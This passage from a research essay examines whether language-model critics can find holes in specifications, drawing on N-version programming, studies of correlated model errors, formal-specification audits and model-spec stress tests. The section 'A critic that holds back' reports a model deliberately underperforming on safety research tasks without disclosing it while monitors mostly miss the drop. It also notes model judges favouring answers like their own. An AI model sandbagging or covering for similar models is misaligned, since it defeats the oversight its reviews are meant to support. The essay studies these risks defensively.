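Suppose an outcome counts as a hole if a majority of residents score it 5 or more. Then only 19 °C is a hole, and the specification allows a lounge that makes two people ill. Majority rule is simple and gives everyone equal weight, but it ignores how much is at stake for each person.

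If one strong objection is enough for a veto, the two residents are protected, but all three temperatures count as holes and the controller has no acceptable setting. Under a softer rule, the controller chooses the temperature whose strongest objection is mildest, which is 21 °C. The result then depends on the residents' scores, which gives them a reason to exaggerate and requires comparing one person's 6 with another's. A veto works better for serious harms that the controller can avoid with little inconvenience to anyone else, such as a bedroom at −3 °C, than for disagreements about comfort.

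Deliberation can produce options that weren't on the list. For example, the residents might ask for a lounge at 24 °C and a cooler sitting room next door. Ammann wants research on ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications. But discussion takes time, favours confident speakers and is difficult for residents with dementia. In Porter and Votta's inspection experiments, team meetings lost more correct findings than they added.

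A perfect critic would make this problem smaller. The engineers could apply several rules to its predictions and set aside every outcome on which the rules agree, such as the burst pipe, so people would need to discuss only the rest. The critic could also predict how that discussion would end, but the prediction would not give the residents a say. Ammann wants such choices to be legitimate to the people they affect as well as informed by them.

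### Asking for an informed reaction

The critic could predict how residents would react if they were better informed, instead of how they would react to a description. The engineers might ask it how many residents would object, and why, if they knew the temperature at the bed, had spent three evenings in the room and had read ten other outcomes.

Such a prompt would deal with the misleading thermometer if someone, or the model itself, thought of the temperature at the bed. It would help less with a harm that nobody has thought of. The engineers can check some of these predictions by telling a few residents the extra facts and asking for their reactions. They can't do this when nobody knows the relevant facts, as with the diamond's owners.

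FeldmanHall and colleagues tested how much extra detail helps when people imagine discomfort. They made the imaginary version of their task more realistic in three steps, and people said they would keep more money at each step. A longer written description closed only part of the gap between people's answers and real behaviour. The two matched only when people met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, though just 15 people did this version. The care home could likewise ask residents to spend an evening in the lounge at 18 °C before they vote on it, but it could not have them try an outcome that might injure them.

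Reading more cases would let residents revise their criteria before giving a final answer, but those criteria might still not be settled. More information would end only the disagreements that come from misunderstanding. The twelve residents who feel the cold and the two who become ill in the heat may still need different rooms even if they understand each other perfectly.

Replacing the critic with a panel of real residents would remove the critic's prediction errors but none of these other problems. The robot hand fooled real people, and real people misjudged how others would behave with £20 at stake. A trial in one wing would add information that neither the critic nor the panel can get from a description. For example, someone sleeping in Bedroom 4 would notice that the bed was cold.

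## Do models and specification authors miss the same things?

Engineers can't run a trial for every clause, so extra readers will do most of the checking, such as a model that reviews an author's draft or a panel of models that read the same outcomes. An extra reader helps only if it notices something the others missed. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately.

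### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. A computer runs all N programs on every input and takes the majority answer. How much this improves reliability depends on whether the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases, and then ran on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as their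 individual failure rates would produce by chance, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

The shared faults appeared at both universities, so copying does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the rounded comparison that the task required. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. The second mistake came from an incomplete list of cases, as did the gaps in the heating rule.

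Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a six-page specification left little room for diverse programs. In UCLA's own study, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

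In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed together. Two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had told programmers which algorithms to use, and that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of their critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

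Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence itself, but they never concluded that N-version programming is useless, and neither side had tested whether stricter development would remove the shared faults. Their reply mentions a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest this is because test writers probably overlook the same cases as programmers. If so, a specification's critic may overlook the same cases as its author.

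### The same task forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screen. Of those 48, 27 programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

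Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to another language did not reliably help. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

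Some programs from one Gemini model also made a mistake similar to the students' use of cosines. They measured an angle in a way that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when rounded values are compared. Ron and colleagues attribute the model's mistake to an ambiguity in the specification. This is limited evidence that people and models have trouble with the same parts of a task, since it comes from a single geometry problem.

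Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. The worst trios failed on 419, presumably because two members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

If engineers read every outcome that any critic flags, a hole goes unnoticed only when all the critics miss it, so a majority doesn't need to flag it. How often they all miss a hole depends on how much the holes vary in how hard they are to find.

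### Why separate critics miss the same holes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never influence each other. The same argument applies to critics. Let x be a hole in the specification, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen critic misses it. The average of θ over all holes is μ, a typical critic's miss rate.

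For one particular hole, two separately chosen critics both miss with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all holes, that is E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − μ² by definition, so

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

If two critics' misses were independent, the probability that both miss a hole would be only μ². The variance is zero only if every hole is equally hard, so if some holes are harder than others, critics miss the same ones more often than they would by chance.

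Suppose half the holes in a specification are easy to find and half are hard, and each critic misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones, or 30 per cent overall. If two critics' misses are independent within each kind, both will miss 1 per cent of the easy holes and 25 per cent of the hard ones, or 13 per cent overall. That is more than the 9 per cent expected if their misses were independent across all holes. A hole that one critic has missed is probably hard, so the other critic's chance of missing it rises from 30 to 43 per cent.

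The gap widens quickly as critics are added. Take five critics that each miss 30 per cent of holes, and let θ follow a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution. With this distribution, more than nine in ten critics catch about 43 per cent of the holes, and more than nine in ten miss about 8 per cent of them. The chance that all n critics miss is

E[θⁿ] = (0.3/1) × (1.3/2) × (2.3/3) × ... × ((n − 0.7)/n)

| Critics | All miss, if independent | All miss, if θ follows Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
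|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.6% |

Five critics together miss about 44 times as many holes as they would if their misses were independent. Matching five independent critics would take roughly 1,100 critics of this kind.

*Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* (Nicola and Goyal, 1990) proposed the same Beta distribution model for programs that fail together. The test of nine language models below shows that it fits them well too.

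### Critics that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population, so that what is hard for one is hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If critics A and B work by different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and

P(both miss) = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

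The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same holes and negative if each tends to find the holes that the other misses. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer holes than independent critics would. In the example with two kinds of hole, suppose B misses half of the holes that are easy for A and a tenth of those that are hard for A. Only 5 per cent of the holes of either kind then escape both critics, compared with 9 per cent overall if the critics were independent and 13 per cent if both were like A.

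Negative covariance can occur in practice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults, drawn from those found at real signalling contractors. In the second program, only 15 per cent of the code readers missed one particular fault, but 94 per cent of the testers did. For another fault, the figures were 81 and 28 per cent.

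From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs of checks would leave behind.

| Checks | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

One check of each kind beat two of the same kind in both programs, even in the first, where the covariance was slightly positive. Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two rounds of one method are as good as two rounds of the other, one round of each does better than two of either. The percentages come from a small sample, sixteen planted faults and a group of students, but the proof doesn't depend on that data.

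For the care home, the result favours combining a critic that predicts complaints with a very different method, such as a vacuity check or a list of obstacles. A model trained on many complaints about noise may miss an empty room, which a vacuity check would catch.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

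Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies and with different designs. A Google model and one from the start-up Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. Using a model from a different company therefore does not guarantee a different reading.

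*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. It used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance.

These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. A mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error, and some wrong answers are nearly right. Answering an exam question wrongly is also different from missing an objection. Research from 2026 tests models as judges, which is closer to a critic's work.

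Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so each model was in effect predicting a common human judgment. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

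n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Under this formula, no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. Panels of ten people, simulated from the same data, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the models' figure to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

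All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and all nine were right on 290. A Beta distribution with the same average error rate and correlation predicts 47 and 288. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. There is still some room for optimism about using several models to search for holes, because the best single model was wrong on 282 items. Flagging an item if any model objects would have missed far fewer, but with more false alarms. Some models would also have been right by chance, since there were only three possible answers.

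The models in Kohli's panel are old by the standards of late 2026, but other studies from that year report similar patterns.

- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models with wrong answers chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.
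- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.
- Repeating one model adds almost nothing. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of repeated runs of small Qwen models correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one test, and going from one run to five raised one model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

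The table below shows what correlations of this size would mean for five critics that each miss 30 per cent of holes, if θ again follows a Beta distribution. The correlations come from other tasks, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

| Correlation between misses | Where a similar correlation occurs | Holes that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent critics | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | Human forecasters | 2.7% |
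| 0.39 | Kohli's nine judges | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | The Beta(0.3, 0.7) example | 10.6% |
| 0.95 | One small model, asked five times | 27.8% |

### When a model reviews a draft from its own family

Since the holes in a draft are the cases its author overlooked, what matters is how often the critic misses a case given that the author has already missed it:

P(critic misses | author missed) = μ_critic + Cov(θ_author, θ_critic) / μ_author

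If authors and critics find unrelated things hard, the covariance is zero and the critic's ordinary miss rate applies. But suppose one model drafts the heating rule and another from its family reviews it, and both have the same chance of missing any given case. If that chance follows the Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution across cases, the covariance equals its variance, 0.105. The critic then misses 0.3 + 0.105/0.3, or 65 per cent, of the holes in the draft, compared with only 30 per cent of the cases in a randomly chosen benchmark.

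The reviewer may also be too generous. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour any model that makes mistakes similar to their own. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. The link between similarity and a judge's scores remained after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, but they caution that this doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores.

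Using a critic from another model family is an easy precaution, but it probably won't bring the 65 per cent close to 30. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different families.

It is harder to tell how far human authors share models' blind spots, because researchers have mostly compared models with other models. Some overlap is likely. GPT-4o and people both tend to assume that others act rationally, so an author and a model critic could both take it for granted that a cold resident will press the button for more heat. But models are also trained on text from trades that a particular author knows nothing about. A thermostat engineer who has never thought about plumbing may get help from a model trained on many accounts of frozen pipes. A model will probably add most where the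 author lacks specialist knowledge, and least where nearly everyone makes the same assumption.

### What is left after patching

When the authors fix everything a critic finds, only the holes it missed remain, and those are harder to find than average. In the Beta example, a critic that misses 30 per cent of the original holes would miss 65 per cent of those left after one round by a similar critic, 77 per cent after two rounds and 86 per cent after four, even though the critics are no worse. Running the same critic again would find almost nothing, however many holes were left.

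A controller that looks for cheap ways to comply will then use whichever holes remain. Suppose the heating specification has 100 holes, and the weekly savings from exploiting them are spread evenly between £0 and £100. The best hole saves about £99 on average. If the critic is equally likely to catch each hole, whatever it saves, and the authors close 90 of them, the best of the remaining ten still saves about £91 on average. Closing 90 per cent of the holes therefore reduces the largest available saving by only about 8 per cent. Even if only one hole is left, it saves £50 on average.

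The residents may still be better off. If the largest savings come from the most obvious abuses, such as leaving a whole wing to freeze, the critic will probably catch those first. But some of the remaining loopholes will be ones whose harm isn't clear from the description, like the thermometer beside the warm-air outlet. A weak optimiser might never find these, but each patch narrows a strong optimiser's search towards them.

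### A critic that holds back

A model may miss a hole because it cannot recognise it, or because it is working below its ability without any sign of this in its answer. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on some safety research tasks than on comparable tasks with another purpose, and that the model did not disclose this. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice the drop, which the company linked to ethical doubts about the work.

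Reviewing a heating rule is unlikely to raise such doubts. Reviewing a specification for monitoring or restricting AI systems is closer to the tasks in OpenAI's report. If the critic reports no holes, the specification may be sound, the holes may be too hard to find, or the model may not have tried. Extra copies of the same model would not help, since they would probably all hold back on the same task. Engineers could give the critic the same outcomes with different descriptions of the project's purpose and compare the results. They also need some holes they already know about.

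### Planting holes

The railway experiment suggests making planted holes realistic by basing them on faults that people have actually made. The care home's engineers could use incident reports from other buildings, or delete a clause that an earlier review added and check whether the critic proposes adding it. They should mix the resulting outcomes with ordinary ones so that nothing in the prompt identifies them as tests.

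Planted holes can also reveal shared blind spots. If two critics each miss 9 of 30 planted holes and their misses are independent, they should miss about three of the same ones. If they miss seven of the same ones, the second critic adds very little, even if a different company made it. This overlap is a better guide to choosing a panel than the names of the models.

Thirty plants give only a rough estimate of a critic's recall. If the critic finds 21 of them, its real recall could be anywhere between about 52 and 83 per cent. A modest number of plants also can't show that two critics almost never miss the same hole. If each misses 1 per cent of holes and their misses are independent, both should miss one in 10,000. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 plants with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental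 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability.

And because the plants include only holes that somebody has imagined, two critics may both score perfectly while sharing a blind spot.

### Choosing the next reader

Adding another kind of automated judge doesn't always provide a different view. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a panel of three language models with a decision model, a cheaper and faster type of judge. On 82 of the 83 questions that the decision model got confidently wrong, the panel's median verdict was the same wrong answer. Both applied the same rubric to the same text. The code readers and testers in the railway experiment differed more, because one group read the program and the other watched what it did.

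People can know things that aren't in the description. A caretaker knows which pipes run along the outside wall, and a night nurse knows who sleeps badly. Five critics with the Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution would together miss 10.6 per cent of holes, and a sixth such critic would reduce that to 9.4 per cent. Suppose the sixth critic is instead a person whose misses are unrelated to theirs. If that person also misses 30 per cent of holes, the combined figure falls to 3.2 per cent, and even if the person misses half, it falls to 5.3 per cent.

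What real people miss will be somewhat related to what a model misses, because models learned from what people wrote. People also share mistakes with one another, and the students of 1986 made many of the same ones. But the teams in N-fold inspection noticed different things, and reviewers are more likely to do so when they have different jobs. Before showing the caretaker any flagged outcomes, the engineers could ask him which rooms he would check first in a cold week.

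## Have model critics found real flaws in specifications?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams gave language models actual specifications and counted the flaws the models found. These counts are more direct evidence about critics than survey predictions or agreement between models. But hardly any of the teams could check the flaws against the intent behind the specification, so they judged whether a flaw was real by other means, such as a set of tests, a proof, an expert's formula or another language model.

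### Cases that separate candidate specifications

A model can help an author by producing a case on which two readings of a requirement differ, without having to judge either reading. TiCoder, one of the systems that Lahiri describes, does this for ordinary programs. Suppose a user asks for the elements that two lists share. A language model writes several candidate programs, along with tests on which they may give different results, and the user says whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should produce [2, 2]. If she says no, the tool discards every program that keeps repeats. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of correct assessments of AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The developers worked on benchmark problems, so they had to recognise an intent that somebody else had written down.

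*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to safety requirements in temporal logic, which are much closer to the heating rule. Its 218 requirements include 121 for a medical ventilator, 46 for robots in the nuclear industry and 15 for aircraft. In the paper's tool, ARTEMIS, a language model proposes formal versions of a requirement. A model checker then finds a trace (a short history of the system) that some versions allow and others forbid.

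At the care home, the requirement might be "if the lounge falls below 18 °C, the boiler starts". One formal version requires the boiler to run at the moment the temperature drops below 18 °C, while another requires it to run at every reading below 18 °C. If the boiler starts, stops after a minute and leaves the lounge at 15 °C all evening, that trace satisfies only the first version. A resident who rejects the trace rules out the flawed version without reading a formula.

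ARTEMIS looks for traces that split the remaining versions roughly in half, so narrowing a thousand versions to one takes about ten questions. It never needed more than 11 traces for one requirement, while an earlier tool that compares versions in pairs needed up to 93.

In this comparison, a program took the place of the user. It accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so it never hesitated or made a mistake. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the list of versions to make sure it contained a correct one. For 14 per cent of the requirements, the language model had not produced a plausible version after 1,000 attempts. Without the expert's formula on the list, an author of one of these requirements could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula.

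### Reading a formula against its requirement

Other researchers ask a model whether a finished formula means the same as the sentence it should express. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assembles 3,234 pairs of sentences and formal statements in four languages, and 1,380 of the pairs do not match. In one mismatch, the sentence asks for a program that removes the front element of a list, but the formal contract describes removing the last. A verifier can't catch this because it isn't given the sentence. All 182 faulty examples in the language Dafny passed verification.

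The researchers made most of these faults by deliberately altering correct pairs, for example by negating a statement or changing a number, so no reader had to decide whether the faults were real. The collection also includes more than a thousand formulas that they rewrote without changing the meaning, so a critic can't score well just by spotting edited formulas.

In the claimcheck tool, one model translates the formula into English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement without seeing the formula. This stops the first model from reading the requirement into the formula. When the researchers showed the first model the requirement, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faults. The care home's engineers have a similar reason to let someone who doesn't know a rule's purpose describe its outcomes. A writer who knows the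 rule is meant to provide comfort may call a steady 18 °C comfortable and leave out the fan.

Amster and colleagues score critics by averaging their accuracy on faulty and on faithful pairs. On this score, two-step prompting does better than a single question in all four languages, even when the single prompt includes the same list of common faults and harmless rewrites. But separating the two kinds of error shows a trade-off that is not visible in the average.

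| Language and method | Faulty pairs missed | Faithful pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single question | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Dafny, two steps | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean, single question | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| Lean, two steps | 11.6% | 12.6% |

In Dafny, the two-step method raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer flaws. In Lean, it more than halves the false alarms but misses about 77 of the 665 faulty statements, compared with 27 for the single question. The single question therefore suits a Lean author who worries more about missed flaws than about time spent reading false alarms. The choice matters less with a better model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 per cent on the averaged measure with a single question, and a version of the two-step method added almost nothing once that question included the list.

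Faults are common enough in real specifications to make this kind of review efficient. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers inspected its specifications and found that roughly one in ten was too weak and another one in six did not express the task properly. At those rates, about four in five flags from a critic with the two-step Dafny scores would be correct, compared with about one in seven in the earlier example of a search through 10,000 outcomes.

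*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic on mistakes that a model had made by itself. GPT-5.3-codex wrote formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and then judged the 527 that compiled. A specification counted as faulty if it failed any of the official contest tests or any of the inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. The model flagged 142 of the 191 faulty specifications (74 per cent) and 26 of the 336 that passed every test (7.7 per cent).

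One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. The model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. The tests found this fault by running a concrete case. Tests are more dependable than another model's opinion, but a specification can pass them all and still be wrong, so some of the 26 apparent false alarms may have been correct.

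GPT-5.3-codex was reviewing its own drafts, which makes shared blind spots especially likely. No other model judged the same specifications, so we can't tell how many of the 49 missed faults another model would have caught. Failure to understand the problems doesn't fully explain the faults. Agarwal and colleagues checked 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification, and it solved 153 of them in ordinary code.

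A critic that does well on one collection may do worse on another. In *MathAtlas* (2026), CriticLean, a model that judges formal mathematics, did well on two existing tests but was less accurate on new material. GPT-5.2, with a prompt written for the task, did better on the new material and worse on the old, perhaps because the examples in its prompt came from the new collection. Engineers who tune a critic on heating rules should therefore retest it before using it on ventilation rules.

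### Meeting the letter of a specification

Comparing a formula with its sentence can't reveal the gaps in the heating rule, so a critic also has to look for behaviour that satisfies the formula but still fails people. AlphaVerus, which Amster and colleagues cite, includes a similar step, in which a model tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification. The care home's engineers could ask a model for a trivial controller that passes the verifier. It might run the fans until everyone leaves, then turn off the heating.

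Lahiri describes an easier check that needs no new program. The tester replaces a test's correct output with a wrong one and checks whether the specification rejects it. On specifications that people had already labelled, automated checks for soundness and completeness found three wrong labels and two inconsistencies that the labellers had missed. Engineers could likewise take a week that residents liked, change one thing at a time, such as the fan speed or the rate of warming, and read every altered week that the specification still accepts. The residents would have to say which changes made the week worse, because a different fan speed, unlike a wrong output, is not necessarily worse.

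*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used models to audit formal specifications for real software. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a specification of the corrected behaviour for each of 500 issues reported in software projects, and did this for each of three verification systems. Three model auditors then looked for faults in each specification, running candidate programs through the verifier as they worked. On average, only 56 per cent of the specifications satisfied a majority of the auditors on all five audit criteria.

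The main problem was omission. About 42 per cent of the specifications left part of the required behaviour unconstrained, while only 4 per cent let a faulty program pass within the functions they covered. The heating rule has the same weakness, since it covers the temperature of occupied rooms but not the fans.

Language models decided whether something was missing, but tests written by people give their verdicts some support. In another experiment, Claude wrote both a specification and a code change for each issue, and the auditors saw only the specification. They rejected 92 per cent of the specifications whose code change later failed the project's hidden, human-written tests, compared with 51 per cent of those whose change passed.

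The 51 per cent could still mean that the auditors were too strict, or that the hidden tests were too weak. There is separate evidence that the tests were weak. Without any specification, Claude appeared to fix 85 per cent of the issues. Auditors then looked for new tests that the official correction passed and Claude's change failed, and the share of issues counted as fixed fell to 58 per cent. These tests are better evidence than a vote because anyone can run them.

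Finding omissions would be worth the effort. Claude fixed no more issues when it wrote its own specification first, but it fixed about 95 per cent of them when Ma and colleagues gave it a specification that had passed their checks.

A model that reads the existing system before writing a specification may copy the system's faults. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that a verifier accepted for incorrect programs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the program's error and 12 that were merely too weak in one set of tests, and 21 and 13 in another. If the care home's engineers asked a model to draft rules from the current controller's code, the draft could turn the controller's faults into requirements.

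A proof checker can confirm some flaws without relying on anyone's opinion. *Vero* (2026) describes a benchmark for verified software in which an AI agent can submit a machine-checked proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs can show that specifications are too strict, but not that they fail to rule out incorrect programs.

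### Reasons a safety argument might fail

Engineers of aircraft, medical devices and similar systems often write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt one of the claims. In 2024 Gohar and colleagues proposed CoDefeater, which asks a language model for defeaters, and tried it on the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and on a small drone. The model suggested some defeaters that analysts already knew about and some feasible new ones. The researchers assessed the suggestions themselves, and two systems are too few to give more than a rough idea of what the model misses.

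The method could help check assumptions that a search through outcomes never tests. Suppose the care home's safety argument is that the pipes can't freeze because every room stays above 5 °C. A language model might expose a fault in the world model by generating the objection that the thermometer hangs on an inside wall and the pipes run along an outside one.

### Rules for the behaviour of AI models

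The largest search for flaws examined AI companies' specifications, which describe in ordinary language how their models should respond to users and are used in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) reasoned that models will respond differently from one another if the rules conflict or leave a gap.

Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, along with versions in which the user pushes for one side. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50 per cent saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats, so a model has to choose between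 doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. After removing failed attempts and near-duplicates, they had over 300,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each one. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each response received the score of the closest match. Let rᵢᵛ be model i's score on value v. The disagreement among a group of models M on scenario x is

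D(x, M) = max over v in {v₁, v₂} of SD({rᵢᵛ : i in M})

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on the first value, and 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 on the second. The standard deviations are 1.96 and 0.98, so D is 1.96. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

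They then tested whether disagreement points to faulty rules, using five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification for them. Three language models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read the specification and judged whether the responses complied. A response failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7 per cent of scenarios with low disagreement and 9.7 per cent of those with high disagreement.

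Some of these failures revealed contradictions. OpenAI's specification tells models to assume the best intentions, but also restricts help that could cause harm. When a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model can break one of these rules whether it helps or refuses. Other failures came from vague wording, such as the instruction to take an "objective point of view" on a question where any position favours somebody.

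Three models judged compliance in these counts, with no human judges, and they agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of 5,000 responses, while the other two flagged about 36 per cent each. If one judge's objection had been enough, the figure for high-disagreement scenarios would have been 49.4 per cent instead of 9.7 per cent. One judge, o3, was also one of the five models being judged.

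Zhang and colleagues examined cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. Such cases show an author which sentences need rewriting, but they are a poor basis for counting flaws. Since an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure, scenarios that are hard to judge could raise both the disagreement and the failure rate.

These failures also differ from holes. If every response breaks the rules, the models may have disobeyed, or the rules may be impossible to follow. Holes are more likely where models respond very differently and the judges pass every response. This happened in 17.9 per cent of the scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI's models. In one, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways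 to protect oneself and others offered no alternatives. The rules allowed both responses. Zhang and colleagues thought the response with alternatives was arguably better, but they did not ask people in that situation.

### Flaws on which every model agrees

The disagreement score D is zero when all the models receive the same scores, whether their shared response is good or bad, so it cannot reveal a failure that they all share. In one scenario with little disagreement, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification, models should present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. The compliance check could flag these refusals because it could compare them with a written rule. Without that rule, neither the disagreement score nor the compliance check would have detected a problem.

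Scenarios on which models mostly agree can still contain many failures if there are enough of them. If 270,000 of 300,000 scenarios have low disagreement and every model fails in 0.7 per cent of them, that gives 1,890 unanimous failures. The other 30,000, with high disagreement and a rate of 9.7 per cent, would give 2,910. Reading only the high-disagreement scenarios would be efficient, but it would miss about two-fifths of the unanimous failures.

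Comparing drafts of a formal specification also can't reveal a flaw that all of them share. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-codex write a specification three times for each of their 581 problems. For 237 problems, some drafts were right and others wrong, so a case on which they disagreed could expose the fault. For another 142, all three drafts were wrong, and a comparison might alert the author only if they were wrong in different ways.

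### Unstated needs and loopholes

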